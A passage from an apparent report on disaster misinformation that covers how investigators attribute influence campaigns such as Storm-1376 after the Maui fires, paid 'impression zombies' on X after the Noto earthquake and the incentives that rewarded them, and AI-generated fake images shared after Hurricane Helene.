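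Americans brought the idea of a secret weapon to a large audience. On 10 August, four days before the first Chinese article, the internet personality Stew Peters wrote that only a "directed energy weapon" could have caused such destruction. The post had more than 430,000 views by the end of the month, according to *Converging Narratives on Hawaii Wildfires Advance Different Influencers' Objectives* (2023), by the security company Recorded Future. An Instagram video with a similar theory had 24,000 likes by 14 August, the day the Chinese campaign seems to have begun. Recorded Future concluded that the campaign had very likely borrowed from existing conspiracy theories. It also thought that American extremists were citing the campaign's material, which would give Storm-1376 some indirect influence. But if platforms had removed every Storm-1376 account on the first day, the most popular versions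 of the story would still have been online, including Peters's post, whose author was already known.

### How investigators build an attribution

Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023), published six months before the fires, sets out rules for deciding who is behind a campaign. It adapts a method from Pamment and Smith's *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (2022), developed for a NATO-affiliated research center and a European counterpart. Pamment and Smith define an information influence operation as an organized attempt to achieve a specific effect on a target audience, and they acknowledge that this definition assumes somebody planned the operation.

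An investigator first sorts the evidence into three types. Technical evidence is digital traces, such as a website's registration. Behavioral evidence is how accounts act, including when they post and whom they repost. Contextual evidence covers the message, the political situation and who stands to benefit. The investigator also records where each item came from, because people outside a platform or an intelligence agency can see much less than insiders.

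| Evidence | Open sources | Proprietary sources (mostly platforms) | Classified sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Website ownership, IP addresses, business ties | Records from the platform's own systems, such as sign-up data | Intercepted signals, platform data under warrant |
| Behavioral | Posting times, copying, reposting, followers | The same, plus private accounts and closed groups | The same, plus intercepts and human informants |
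| Contextual | Stories, language, political setting, likely beneficiaries | The same, plus records of earlier removals | The same, plus secret political assessments |

Before publishing, the investigator assesses whether naming someone is proportionate, whether publication would reveal private data or secret sources, and what lawsuits or diplomatic trouble could follow. The investigator then states their confidence in the conclusion. Microsoft leaves out classified sources and relies mostly on open ones. It reserves "high confidence" for judgments based on good information, and warns that even these may be wrong.

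The copied string and the order of publication were behavioral evidence. The contextual evidence was that many of the accounts posted only material that suited the Chinese government, including attacks on dissidents. The platforms also had proprietary evidence. Meta told NewsGuard that some of the Facebook accounts belonged to a spam operation from China that the company had been watching since 2019, and Reddit reported similar patterns.

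The investigators still reached different conclusions about the Chinese government's role. Wang and Xu found strong evidence that Chinese speakers had launched the campaign but could not determine whether the government was directly involved. Recorded Future wrote that people aligned with the government and based in China "likely" ran it. Microsoft linked it to the Chinese Communist Party without presenting its evidence or stating its confidence in the Maui finding. Outsiders can check the posts that NewsGuard described, but they have to trust Meta and Microsoft for much of the rest. Pamment and Smith call such borrowed conclusions "inherited" attributions and found that most public attributions are inherited.

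Later versions of the method are meant to be stricter, including the update in *A Framework for Attribution of Information Influence Operations* (Palmertz, Isaksson and Pamment, 2025). Speaking in *Attribution of Information Influence Operations* that November, Palmertz described the mistakes it should prevent. One is overattribution, or drawing strong conclusions from weak signals, and analysts who expect foreign interference are especially prone to it. Another is failing to connect incidents that belong together.

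Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, then tried the method on Russian campaigns about Ukraine. They concluded that a sound attribution needs independent indicators from at least two types of evidence, a stated range of confidence, and a list of gaps. They also adapted a scale from research on cyberattacks to describe how responsible a state is. In a "state-encouraged" operation, officials endorse what others are doing. In a "state-shaped" one, the state gives some support, such as informal coordination. In a "state-coordinated" one, it coordinates outside groups and helps them, often secretly. At the top of the scale, the government uses its own staff and resources.

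Smith and colleagues' main test case was a set of stories about Ukrainian corruption from the second half of 2023. Analysts collected more than 130,000 messages and identified 86 suspicious clusters. Some Telegram channels reposted identical text within one to three minutes of each other. In one incident, 11 accounts left 19 comments that matched templates from a channel called Digital Army of Russia. Smith and colleagues concluded with high confidence that the campaign was somewhere between state-shaped and state-coordinated, although they had no contracts or payment records.

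Part of this reasoning is circular. The analysts had classified incidents as pro-Kremlin partly because the messages agreed with Kremlin propaganda, then counted that agreement as evidence of Russian involvement. The comment templates are much better evidence, because someone had handed out instructions and people had followed them. Smith and colleagues are also inconsistent about "high" confidence, which they list as 60 to 79 out of 100 in a comparison of scales but use for 80 percent or more in the corruption case.

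### What defenders can do with an attribution

The most immediate use of attribution is removing a network. After NewsGuard reported the Maui accounts, Facebook, Tumblr, YouTube, Medium and Reddit seem to have taken some down. Meta and Reddit could connect some of them to an operation they already knew about, so earlier investigations probably saved time. But platforms don't always remove fake accounts they know about. Pamment and Smith describe an experiment in which researchers paid €300 for more than 50,000 fake likes and other engagements, then reported the accounts responsible. A month later, 80 percent were still active.

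Governments can also impose sanctions. The European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, and there was little doubt about who owned them. Attribution was useful again when analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, later looked for websites that got around the ban. They counted a site as part of RT's network only if it matched on at least two technical signs, such as a shared IP address and a shared code for tracking visitors. According to Smith and colleagues, more than 85 percent of visits to these replacement sites came from EU countries.

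The scale of state responsibility is meant to help governments choose a proportionate response. Smith and colleagues suggest that a state-shaped campaign may warrant a diplomatic protest, while one that is fully part of the government justifies sanctions or legal action.

Exposure might also deter attackers from trying again. Palmertz argues that exposure can force an attacker to rebuild and shows them that defenders are watching. It can also backfire, because an attacker may take publicity as proof that a campaign is working and put more money into it. Exposure did not deter Storm-1376. Recorded Future and NewsGuard had both exposed the Maui campaign by 11 September 2023. In late November a train carrying molten sulfur derailed in Kentucky, and about a week later the group was urging people to consider whether the US government had caused it.

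AI developers can ban the accounts that a campaign uses to make its content. In May 2024, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to Spamouflage that had used its models to write posts in several languages and to debug code. A developer can see requests that never become public posts, so it may notice a campaign before the platforms do. But it sees only how its own product is used, and a group can switch to another company's tool or to a model run on its own computers. Microsoft's account of Maui does not name the software that made the fire pictures. Developers can also ban individuals unconnected to a campaign, but each of those bans stops only one person.

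### An invented example: one clip and 500 accounts

In this invented case, a hobbyist makes an AI clip of a flood sweeping away a bridge and posts it with an AI label. Weeks later, a real flood happens, and someone reposts the clip as news without the label. Over the next ten hours, 500 people who don't know each other download and repost it. Some ask for prayers, some want followers, and others add the claim that a neighboring country opened a dam.

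An analyst starts with technical evidence and finds 500 copies of the same file. The copies have a common source, but one person doesn't necessarily control the accounts. A watermark might identify the AI tool, and the tool's developer might be able to identify the hobbyist, who labeled the clip honestly. The platform can check its own records, which show different email addresses, devices and locations. A few accounts share an IP address, but only because their owners use the same mobile network. An analyst could easily mistake this for a sign of coordination. In one of Smith and colleagues' cases, a website shared an address with about 1,700 others. They treated this as a likely sign of coordinated operations, though they also warned that such features often have innocent explanations.

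The behavioral evidence looks more incriminating. The accounts posted the same video, many with the same caption, in quick succession. Smith and colleagues call identical reposts within one to three minutes a strong indicator of automation. But 500 posts in 600 minutes means one every 1.2 minutes on average. If people post at random times, the share of gaps between consecutive posts that last three minutes or less is about

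1 − e^(−3/1.2) ≈ 0.92

So about 92 percent of the gaps would look suspicious even though nobody coordinated the posts. Real posts would cluster even more, because people react to the same news alerts. The short interval is better evidence in the Ukrainian case, where it involved a limited number of channels and came with other signs of organization. For the flood clip, the analyst could check whether the same accounts also post together about unrelated subjects. Most of these 500 accounts would not, although fans of the same popular page might.

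Contextual evidence is just as misleading here. The clip spread right after a flood, when it could do the most damage, but any flood clip would spread then. The claim about the dam also matches what a hostile government's media have been saying. Several parties could benefit and are therefore suspects, including that government, the domestic opposition and anyone who earns money from views. Microsoft notes in its rules that several countries often have similar priorities, and that one country can design a campaign to look like another's.

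An intelligence agency could look for secret orders or payments, but it probably wouldn't. Pamment and Smith explain that agencies need a legal reason to investigate and concentrate on a few persistent adversaries. Even if an agency looked and found nothing, that finding would be provisional.

The suspicious behavior and suspicious context don't satisfy the rule about two types of evidence, because the indicators have to be independent. The flood explains both, since it made many people post at once and made the subject timely. A careful analyst would report that they had found no responsible actor and had very low confidence in any coordination. The legal and ethical assessment also weighs against a public accusation, because accusing 500 people, many of them sincere, would be far out of proportion.

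Suppose 20 of the 500 accounts did belong to a single business that posts for money. Pamment and Smith's method can handle this case well. In one of their worked scenarios, a platform finds dozens of accounts with one owner, all spreading clickbait, and attributes them with high confidence. Removing the 20 accounts would still leave 480 copies of the clip. The benefit would depend on the 20 accounts' share of the audience, as with the 30 accounts behind most reposts of the fake Sandy pictures. The platform could check that share by counting views.

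### Why attribution is still worth doing

States sometimes exploit disasters without inventing anything. During the Maui fires, Russian state media mostly repeated genuine American complaints about the government's response and contrasted aid for Hawaii with aid for Ukraine. A fact-checker would have found little to correct in many of those complaints, but readers could still benefit from knowing that a foreign government was promoting them. Foreign outlets also promoted rumors about Hurricane Helene in 2024.

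Exposing a campaign can be worthwhile even if it reached few people. Storm-1376 has operated across more than 175 websites and 58 languages, and it can try again with little effort whenever there is a new disaster. Knowing its habits helps defenders recognize its next attempt faster. On the day of Taiwan's election in January 2024, the group posted audio, probably AI-generated, of a businessman endorsing a candidate he had not endorsed. According to Microsoft, YouTube acted before many users had heard it. Knowing that a campaign failed is also useful. Without NewsGuard's figures, officials in Hawaii could easily have blamed China for a theory that Americans were spreading mostly on their own.

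Pamment and Smith point out that research on a campaign's techniques is valuable even when nobody can confirm who ran it. For example, a platform could use the stray timestamp in the Maui posts to find more copies without deciding whether the Chinese government was involved.

### Who gets named, and when

Political judgment affects who gets named and when, which is the stronger objection to relying on attribution. Pamment and Smith write that a government's decision to attribute is ultimately political and that events unrelated to the campaign can influence it. Smith and colleagues add that leaders sometimes stay silent despite strong evidence or accuse others on weaker evidence.

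Governments may avoid publicly blaming another state because doing so can look partisan at home or provoke a government they need for other purposes. The Obama administration waited until after the 2016 US election to impose sanctions on Russia for interfering in it. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the administration had held back partly because it feared seeming to help one candidate. According to press accounts that Pamment and Smith cite, the EU's diplomatic service softened a 2020 report on COVID-19 disinformation under pressure from Beijing. Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, denied this. A government's silence therefore doesn't show that a campaign had no organizer. An accusation can also come without proof, as one did after the Venezuelan earthquakes of 2026.

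Researchers and platforms also attribute campaigns unevenly. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations and found that 49 percent attributed activity to actors in Russia and 12 percent to actors in Iran. They doubt that this reflects the real distribution of threats. Investigators know Russian methods well, Western organizations give Russia priority, and there are legal precedents for naming it. Three American organizations produced half the reports, and all three received data from platforms. Companies may also consider whether they will lose access to a country's market if they name its government.

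A false flood video in Nepal or Venezuela is less likely to attract investigators than one that affects an American election, even if it does more harm. Only four of the 59 reports contained no attribution, either original or borrowed. But the collection is a poor guide to how often investigators find nobody to attribute the content to, since researchers have little reason to publish a long report about strangers who happened to post the same thing.

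Focusing on foreign culprits can also distract from the larger share of false content that is produced at home. When the EU's diplomatic service blamed Russia and China for coordinated campaigns about COVID-19, EU DisinfoLab urged caution, arguing that an overwhelming majority of the false content came from inside the EU and required different tools.

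## The Noto earthquake of 2024: false posts made for advertising money

A magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck the Noto Peninsula in central Japan on 1 January 2024 and killed more than 200 people. The next day a passenger jet collided with a coast guard plane at Tokyo's Haneda airport. On X, accounts outside Japan posted much of the copied material about both events. Many of their owners seem to have done it for money rather than for a government.

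Japanese users call such accounts "impression zombies". An impression is one display of a post on a screen. Kaori Iida, who runs digital news at the public broadcaster NHK, defined the zombies as accounts that swarm around popular posts, stealing their wording or adding meaningless replies, according to ABU's *Look out! The world of fake news & impression zombies* (2024). NHK found a man in Pakistan who admitted passing off footage of Japan's 2011 earthquake as footage of the Noto earthquake. He had received US$75 for it.

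### Copied posts and false calls for help

The most detailed count comes from *令和６年能登半島地震におけるデジタル空間の偽誤情報流通状況の報告*, by Shibuya and Nakazato (2024) of the University of Tokyo. They collected 2,304,438 Japanese-language posts, excluding reposts, that contained the word "earthquake" and appeared between the afternoon of 1 January and the end of 3 January. They then searched for copies among posts with terms linked to false claims, such as "artificial earthquake" or the hashtag #SOS. They counted a text as copied if at least ten accounts had posted it in sufficiently similar words. The search found 54 such texts and 3,938 copies, including 1,742 of a single text.

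Accounts that apparently did not belong to Japanese speakers posted 91.9 percent of the copies, compared with about 17 percent of all earthquake posts. Shibuya and Nakazato inferred language from profile descriptions, so they probably misclassified some accounts. Non-Japanese accounts posted the earliest version of only 55.1 percent of the copied texts, which suggests that copiers often took their material from Japanese users.

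The copies made up less than 0.2 percent of the collected posts. The true share was probably higher, because the collection on 23 January missed anything already deleted and the search for copies covered only posts with the chosen terms. Not all the copies were false; some expressed sympathy with Japan or described the Haneda collision.

The copied calls for help were potentially the most harmful. Many described someone trapped in a damaged building and gave a real or invented address. Even a genuine request becomes misleading when strangers copy it to their own accounts, because readers can't tell who needs help or whether it has already come. Two people who classified the likely motives behind a smaller set of posts from news reports thought that people might have copied rescue requests either to help or to collect views. The Japan Times (2024) reported that a man arrested over a false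 rescue request had said he wanted a lot of responses.

Kentaro Torizawa of NICT, a Japanese government research institute, examined the calls for help separately (Torizawa, 2024, *NICTにおける取り組み、検討のご紹介*). The institute's software analyzed a tenth of all Japanese-language posts on X and flagged reports that other posts contradicted. In the first 24 hours, it found 1,091 reports of people who needed rescue. Researchers later checked the flagged posts by looking up addresses, tracing the original accounts and comparing the text with news reports about hoaxes. They estimated that 104 posts were false. For the main shock of the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake, the software had found 573 such reports. The researchers identified only one false post from that disaster, and it dated from just after the foreshock.

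This is a striking increase, but 96 of the 104 false posts concerned one city, Nanao. All 96 matched hoaxes that the media had already described, so they may have been copies of very few texts. In the city of Wajima, the software flagged 150 posts, and the researchers could not show that any of them was false. Torizawa also reported that, for the first time since the system began operating, some users had dismissed a true call for help as a hoax. Rescuers who ignored every flagged post could have missed people who really were trapped.

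The claim that somebody had caused the earthquake artificially was much more common. NHK counted 250,000 posts about it in roughly the first day, some with nearly 8.5 million views, according to *Telling Real from Fake in Disaster Times* (2024), an essay on Nippon.com. X's figure, published in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2024), was about 100,000. Keyword counts like these can include posts denying the claim. The phrase "artificial earthquake" also appeared in X's list of trending topics on 1 January, and Shibuya and Nakazato found it as a hashtag on copied posts about other subjects. Posters looking for views could add whatever phrase was trending.

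Very few of the false Noto posts required generative AI, since people could simply copy a text or an old tsunami video. AI fakes became more prominent in later Japanese disasters. After an earthquake hit Aomori in December 2025, videos that were probably AI-made went viral alongside claims that the earthquake was artificial, according to Jiji Press' *Aomori Quake Disinformation Spreads on Social Media* (2025). Old footage and baseless predictions of further shocks appeared again after the Kumamoto earthquake of 28 July 2026, as Kimura describes in *Disaster misinformation raises stakes for Japan's social media users*.

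### How X paid for attention

Revenue sharing means a platform pays account holders according to the attention their posts receive. X opened its program to more users in August 2023, less than five months before the Noto earthquake. Search Engine Land listed the lowered requirements as a paid subscription, 500 followers and 5 million impressions within three months. X then shared income from advertisements shown among the replies to a creator's posts.

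This arrangement rewarded people for replying to popular posts, because the original post's audience could also see the replies. Unseen Japan's *Impression zombies in Japanese SNS* reports that a man in Pakistan told NHK he had got hooked on the work after posting one-word replies to news about Noto and Haneda. X's rules already barred users from earning money from spam and false claims, but Vice found verified accounts, which paid for a blue check mark, sharing an earthquake video from Turkey as if it showed Japan. It is unknown whether those accounts earned money from it.

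X has changed what it pays for several times since then:

| Date | Basis of payment | Consequence for people who copy or fake |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Advertisements among replies | Replies and copied posts could both earn |
| Late 2024 | Engagement from paying subscribers | Advertisements no longer determined the amount |
| January 2026 | Subscribers' views in the Home feed | Replies stopped earning |
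| March 2026 | As before | Undisclosed AI videos of armed conflict cost 90 days of payments |
| September 2026 | A new program for original content | Simple copying should not qualify |

Along with the January 2026 change, X announced in *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026) that it had more than doubled the amount available to creators. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that about half of reply spam had come from people gaming the program in Telegram groups, as PPC Land reported. If Bier's figure is right, many of the zombies were not acting entirely separately but shared methods or helped each other gain views, although they didn't need to agree on a political message or even a subject.

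By its last months, the program required creators to have 500 verified followers. X's *Creator Revenue Sharing* page listed a minimum payout of $30 and stated that views from subscribers on more expensive plans could be worth more. X paid every two weeks, and creators had to verify their identity with the payment company Stripe. The list of eligible countries included India, Bangladesh and Nigeria but not Pakistan. Excluding a country is a crude way to stop engagement farming, because it also shuts out everyone there who posts honestly, and someone with access to a payment account elsewhere may get around it.

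### An invented example: income and penalty

Suppose somebody posts an AI-made video of a collapsing building after an earthquake. The video costs nothing to make. It has a 5 percent chance of going viral and earning $200, and otherwise it earns nothing. The expected income is

0.05 × $200 = $10

The account usually earns $100 a month, so losing payments for 90 days would cost about $300. Assume that X notices only videos that go viral, and that it detects a share q of those. The expected loss is

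0.05 × q × $300 = $15q

The poster profits on average if $15q is less than $10, which means X detects fewer than two-thirds of the viral fakes. For an account that normally earns only $20 a month, the penalty is $60 and the expected loss is at most $3, so the video would be profitable on average even if X detected every viral fake.

X could make fakes less profitable by also withholding the $200 from a viral post, which would reduce the expected income to $10 × (1 − q). In a July 2024 note in the Birdwatch Archive (2024), a user wrote that a Community Note would strip a zombie's post of its income. If X withheld this income, the first account would lose money on average once X detected more than 40 percent of its viral fakes, and the smaller account once X detected more than about 77 percent. Withholding the income from the post therefore matters most for accounts with little other income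 to lose.

Payment penalties also allow more time than corrections or removals, which have to come within hours to protect most viewers. A platform that pays every two weeks can take several days to establish that a video is fake and still withhold the money. The penalty affects whether the poster, and others who hear about it, will expect to profit next time, but it doesn't help people who have already seen the video.

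The example leaves out the value of new followers, whom a poster may keep after losing the payment. It also assumes that the poster knows the rules and calculates sensibly. Someone who has heard about a stranger making $200 may try anyway.

### Paid posters and follower seekers elsewhere

DiResta and Goldstein had already found a similar business on Facebook. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (2024), they studied more than 100 pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Some pages sent visitors to websites full of advertisements, and others tried to sell products that did not exist or to obtain personal information. Many built an audience for purposes that were hard to determine. Some groups of pages shared administrators, so removing a network could have disrupted part of the business. Facebook's feed also recommended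 the images to people who did not follow the pages, and many commenters did not seem to realize that the pictures were artificial.

The images were often of children, religious figures or handmade objects, so the study doesn't show how common the practice was after disasters. But it showed early on that people would use image generators to gain an audience without any political aim. Such people received little attention in the 2023 threat model for language models.

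Graphika, François's former employer, found a newer example after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. TikTok accounts posted apparently AI-generated videos of Venezuelans weeping with joy. Their English captions were identical, down to the missing spaces between sentences. At least six of the accounts had begun posting only in December 2025 and had previously shared what looked like AI-generated videos of parents and babies. Graphika concluded that whoever ran them was trying to gain followers rather than promote a political position.

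The change of subject is fairly good evidence for that conclusion, since a political campaign would have little reason to start with babies unless it wanted to build an audience first. As in the invented flood case, the identical captions don't prove that one person ran the accounts. Others could use the videos for different purposes, whatever the original motive. Authentic Instagram accounts and politically aligned accounts on Facebook and X posted the same or similar clips without the original caption.

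Other producers work from templates. In September 2026, Lead Stories' *Storm Of Made-Up Severe Weather Posts Floods Timelines* described AI-made Facebook posts that warned of severe storms in Indiana, Florida, Texas and New Jersey. The maps and city names varied, but the warnings of floods and power cuts followed the same pattern. No post gave a date for its storm, so none went out of date. Somebody could quickly produce one for every US state and wait to see which drew an audience.

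Accounts that specialize in AI content may supply much of the AI imagery people see. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and accounts that mainly mass-produced AI content had posted more than 80 percent of those results. TikTok or the posters had labeled only about half of them as AI-generated. The hashtags concerned subjects such as health, history and Donald Trump, not disasters, and the sample covered only a few days in June 2025. But a platform could recognize many such accounts from what they post, without finding out who owns them.

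### Whether a paid poster is an actor

Paid posters don't fit the usual definitions well. The man who reused the 2011 footage knew where it came from, as François's manipulative actors would, but he was willing to discuss it with a national broadcaster. He also wasn't running an influence operation, because he didn't need to change anyone's mind. He only needed people to look at the video, and would have earned as much from viewers who suspected it was old.

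A threat model can still include him as an actor, because he had a motive (income), a simple method (copying), and a route to an audience (X's feed). A defender can predict his behavior better than that of a hobbyist or a frightened resident. Investigators can also find people like him. In May 2026, the BBC and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism traced overseas makers of fakes.

But X hardly needed journalists to identify the people it was paying, because they had to prove their identity to Stripe before they could receive money. X and Stripe could attribute the posts largely by checking existing records. The difficulty was deciding what to do once they knew who was responsible.

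Banning one poster has a limited effect when the material is easy to copy. If X had removed a single account from the largest group of copies after Noto, more than 1,700 copies could have remained. People were still searching for earthquake news, and the feed would have shown them another post in its place, which might have been genuine news or another copy.

Some accounts are harder to replace than others, though. Anyone can paste a rescue request in a few seconds, but it takes time to gain 500 verified followers and 5 million impressions. A ban from the payment program can therefore be a serious loss for an established poster, even if it does little to reduce the total number of fakes. As with the Sandy photographs, the effect of bans would also depend on how much of the audience a few accounts drew. Shibuya and Nakazato did not report how views were distributed.

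### Taking away the reward

Cutting off payment for false posts removes the financial motive for both the original poster and anyone who might replace them. *Telling Real from Fake in Disaster Times* called for limits on income from false information for this reason. The essay also reported survey research in which many people said they had passed on rumors out of anxiety or to help others. Those people would probably have shared the rumors without payment.

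The timing of the Noto earthquake gives some support to the idea that payments increased false posts. False calls for help were very rare in Torizawa's 2016 data and much more common in 2024, after revenue sharing had begun. Shibuya and Nakazato also found no comparable mass copying on Facebook or Instagram. Neither comparison is conclusive, because X also changed its verification system and weakened its content checks between the two earthquakes, and the Facebook and Instagram data covered only large or prominent accounts and groups. A better test would compare similar disasters before and after X stopped paying for replies in January 2026, using the same method to find copies.

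X introduced a more specific penalty on 3 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel launched airstrikes on Iran. Bier announced that creators who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they were made with AI would lose their payments for 90 days, and permanently after a further violation. X would find violations through Community Notes and through metadata or other signals from AI tools (404 Media, 2026).

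To apply the rule, X needs to know only that the account is in the payment program, that the video depicts armed conflict, that AI made it and that the poster did not say so. X doesn't have to show that the poster meant to deceive or belongs to a campaign. Labeling the video avoids the penalty, so the rule doesn't stop people from making AI videos about war.

Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) called the policy "notably narrow" because it applied neither to accounts outside the program nor to other AI content. Posters still trying to qualify for payment have no payments to lose. Old footage with a false caption, which was among the main kinds of false content after Noto, does not count as AI-generated video. 404 Media also criticized X for leaving the videos online and relying on users to find them. Metadata is only a partial remedy, because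 people can remove it.

X does not seem to have extended the rule to natural disasters. The revenue-sharing page still mentioned only armed conflict in August 2026, when X closed the program to new members. There seems to be no public data on whether the rule reduced undisclosed AI videos or how many accounts lost payments. The threat of a penalty may have persuaded some people to add labels, but others may have moved to another platform or subject. Counting suspensions alone would not distinguish between these outcomes.

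An extension to disasters would be simple to write, and it would cover cases such as the fake videos after the Aomori earthquake. Deciding quickly whether an unlabeled video is artificial would be harder. But wrongly stopping payment would be less serious than wrongly removing a video, because rescuers could still see a genuine video of a trapped family. Stopping payment is therefore particularly suitable for the first hours of a disaster, when nobody can check most claims.

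A stricter version would suspend payments for all posts about a disaster during its first few days, so the platform would not have to judge the poster or the truth of the post. However, honest reporters and witnesses would also lose income, and the suspension would not stop people who post false claims to gain followers for later use.

X has instead replaced the whole program. Moon (2026) reported in *X is replacing revenue sharing with a new original content rewards program* that the old program would end after 7 September. The new one pays for "original and authentic content", which includes meaningful transformations of other people's posts, according to Tubefilter's *X replaces revenue sharing model with new program centered around original content* (2026). It also has stricter rules on AI and conflict, as Pavithran noted in *New rules revealed*.

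This should exclude the typical impression zombie, who copies a rescue request or replies with one word. Whether it would also exclude someone who invents a disaster scene with AI is less clear. The video may count as original because nobody else has posted it, so X would have to reject it as inauthentic or under a separate AI rule. Payment for originality could even encourage people to replace copied footage with newly generated footage, which is harder to trace through an image search. We don't yet know whether X's reviewers will allow that.

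X doesn't control all the money, either. After the July 2026 earthquake in Kumamoto, the Japan Fact-check Center found donation fraud and links to scam sites in prominent posts (JFC, 2026, *熊本地震でも広がるオンライン詐欺*). People who earn money that way will not lose much if X withdraws its payments. Banks, payment services and the companies that host the scam sites are better placed to interrupt that income, though X did suspend accounts that used QR codes for suspicious donation requests after the Noto earthquake, according to MIC.

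### Experiments with other rewards

Most people who share disaster news earn no money from it, but they still receive likes, replies and new followers. Two sets of experiments tested whether different rewards would make people share more accurate information.

Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) argued in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* that platforms train people to share whatever attracts attention, until they do it with little thought about accuracy. Across their studies, the 15 percent of participants with the strongest sharing habits accounted for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the false news shared. In the last study, some participants received points for sharing true headlines and not sharing false ones, others received points for sharing false headlines, and a control group received none. After the points stopped, the people who had been rewarded for accuracy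 still shared a better mix of true and false headlines.

This result is encouraging because the researchers changed people's behavior by changing what was rewarded, without having to persuade anyone to care more about truth. The new behavior lasted for at least the rest of the session. But a session in an online study is much shorter than years of using social media, so an established habit might return once people go back to an ordinary feed.

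Globig, Holtz and Sharot (2023), in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread of misinformation*, tested a reward that other users could give by adding "trust" and "distrust" buttons to a simulated platform. Participants distinguished true posts from false ones better with these buttons than with "like" and "dislike". In further experiments, participants who received trust and distrust reactions to their own posts shared more true posts relative to false ones. The analysis suggested that they gave more weight to evidence about accuracy when deciding what to share.

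Such a system would reach people who share false posts because they believe them or want followers, and a payment penalty has little effect on either group. It would probably work less well against a business that can create accounts to mark its own posts as trusted. The experiments also used news claims that fact-checkers had already assessed, but people reading about an earthquake often cannot tell whether a particular building has collapsed.

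Calls for help would need separate treatment. After Noto, some users dismissed a true request as a hoax, and a "distrust" button would have made that easier. If the platform ranked posts by distrust, a few mistaken readers could hide a post from someone who needed rescue. It could avoid this by using the reactions only as feedback to the poster, or by excluding calls for help from the system and sending them to emergency services to check.

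## Hurricane Helene in 2024: fake images, sincere sharers and official rumor pages

Hurricane Helene reached Florida on 26 September 2024, less than six weeks before the US presidential election. It brought as much as 30 inches of rain (Long, 2026, *After the Flood Came the Lies*), and floods and mudslides devastated western North Carolina. At least 230 people died. Many people who shared the storm's best-known fake image seem to have acted out of sympathy or political anger, so taking away payments would have had little effect on them.

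### The girl with the puppy

The image shows a crying girl in a life jacket, holding a wet puppy in a boat on a flooded street. PolitiFact found three versions, with different dogs and clothes. VERIFY's *Viral images of a crying girl clutching a puppy during Hurricane Helene* traced one of them to a 1 October X post by a user who often shared conservative content, but could not confirm that this user had made it. Stiller (2024), in *Viral X Photo Showing A Young Girl Escaping Flood Water Is AI-Generated*, mentions Patriots.win, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, as the starting point, though possibly for another version. Nobody seems to have identified who made the image.

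On the evening of 2 October the conservative writer Buzz Patterson posted the picture on X with the words "our government has failed us again". The activist Laura Loomer shared it with the comment "so sad", as Futurism reported. Senator Mike Lee of Utah asked followers to caption it, then deleted the post after users pointed out that the picture was fake. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, wrote that the image had been "seared into my mind". Another user said the girl was suffering because the government had chosen to spend disaster money on migrants, according to Digital Camera World's *Politicians distraught over AI image of child and puppy*.

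Other people used the picture without any obvious political purpose. A Threads post asked readers to pray for North Carolina and Tennessee, and some Facebook users thought the photographer deserved a Pulitzer Prize. Click2Houston's *Houstonians learn the cons of a viral AI-generated photo after Hurricane Helene* (2024) reported that Margaret Hernandez, who saw the image in Houston, felt manipulated when she learned it was artificial. A week later, after Hurricane Milton hit Florida, an X user mocked the episode with a picture of an alligator comforting a crying girl in a boat.

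### Sharing as expression

When X users told Kremer that the image was fake, she refused to remove it. "I don't know where this photo came from and honestly, it doesn't matter," she wrote, adding that it was "emblematic" of what people were suffering. 404 Media's *Hurricane Helene and the ‘Fuck It’ Era of AI-Generated Slop* describes people who knew AI had made the picture and did not care, because it captured a feeling that was politically useful to them.

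Sharing as expression means posting something to show a feeling or loyalty, whether or not it is literally true. Renée DiResta, who had earlier studied AI images on Facebook pages, compared sharing political AI images to the way fans show support. In Huo (2024), *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season*, DiResta called the images a way to "signal interest and support for a candidate". Campaigns can then repost them and appear to be in on the joke.

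This doesn't fit a model of deception in which one person knows the truth and tries to make others believe something false. Kremer did not claim to know where the picture came from, and by the end she was not asking anyone to believe that the girl existed. She was claiming that people were suffering, which was true. Other users added that the Biden administration was to blame, which is a political judgment. Fact-checkers don't refute either claim by showing that the girl has too few fingers.

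Emily Vraga, who studies health communication, gave Huo a similar example. Some misleading pictures about vaccines show enormous needles, but telling people that real needles are smaller does little to change the impression that vaccines are unnatural and dangerous. Huo also cites research in which fact-checks of Trump corrected Americans' beliefs about particular facts without changing their opinion of him. A comparable study in Australia, however, found that fact-checks did change how people felt about politicians.

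Kremer's reply is weaker evidence of an expressive motive than it first appears, because she wrote it after other users had embarrassed her, when "it doesn't matter" was a convenient thing to say. Her original caption reads as if she believed the picture. Lee deleted the image, so at least one politician minded sharing a fake, or minded being seen to share one. Nobody has counted how many people knowingly kept the image up, how many deleted it and how many never learned it was fake.

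Labels and corrections are still worth having because they also reach viewers like Hernandez, who did care whether the girl was real. There were plenty of genuine photographs of the flood, and offering them might help people who mainly want to express sympathy. That would do less for someone who wanted a picture of government failure.

### Where the other false claims came from

Claims about federal aid mostly concerned FEMA, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which coordinates the US government's disaster relief. People said that survivors would get only $750, that FEMA had spent its money on migrants, and that it was confiscating donations and land. NPR's *How FEMA tries to combat rumors and conspiracy theories* (2024) notes that the $750 claim had already circulated after the Maui wildfires. In 2024, Fox News gave it new support with a clip of Vice President Kamala Harris that ended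 before she listed the other kinds of help. In Jurecic and Starbird (2024), *Lies and Rumors After Hurricanes Helene and Milton*, Jurecic says that Fox did a lot to spread the claim but may not have started it.

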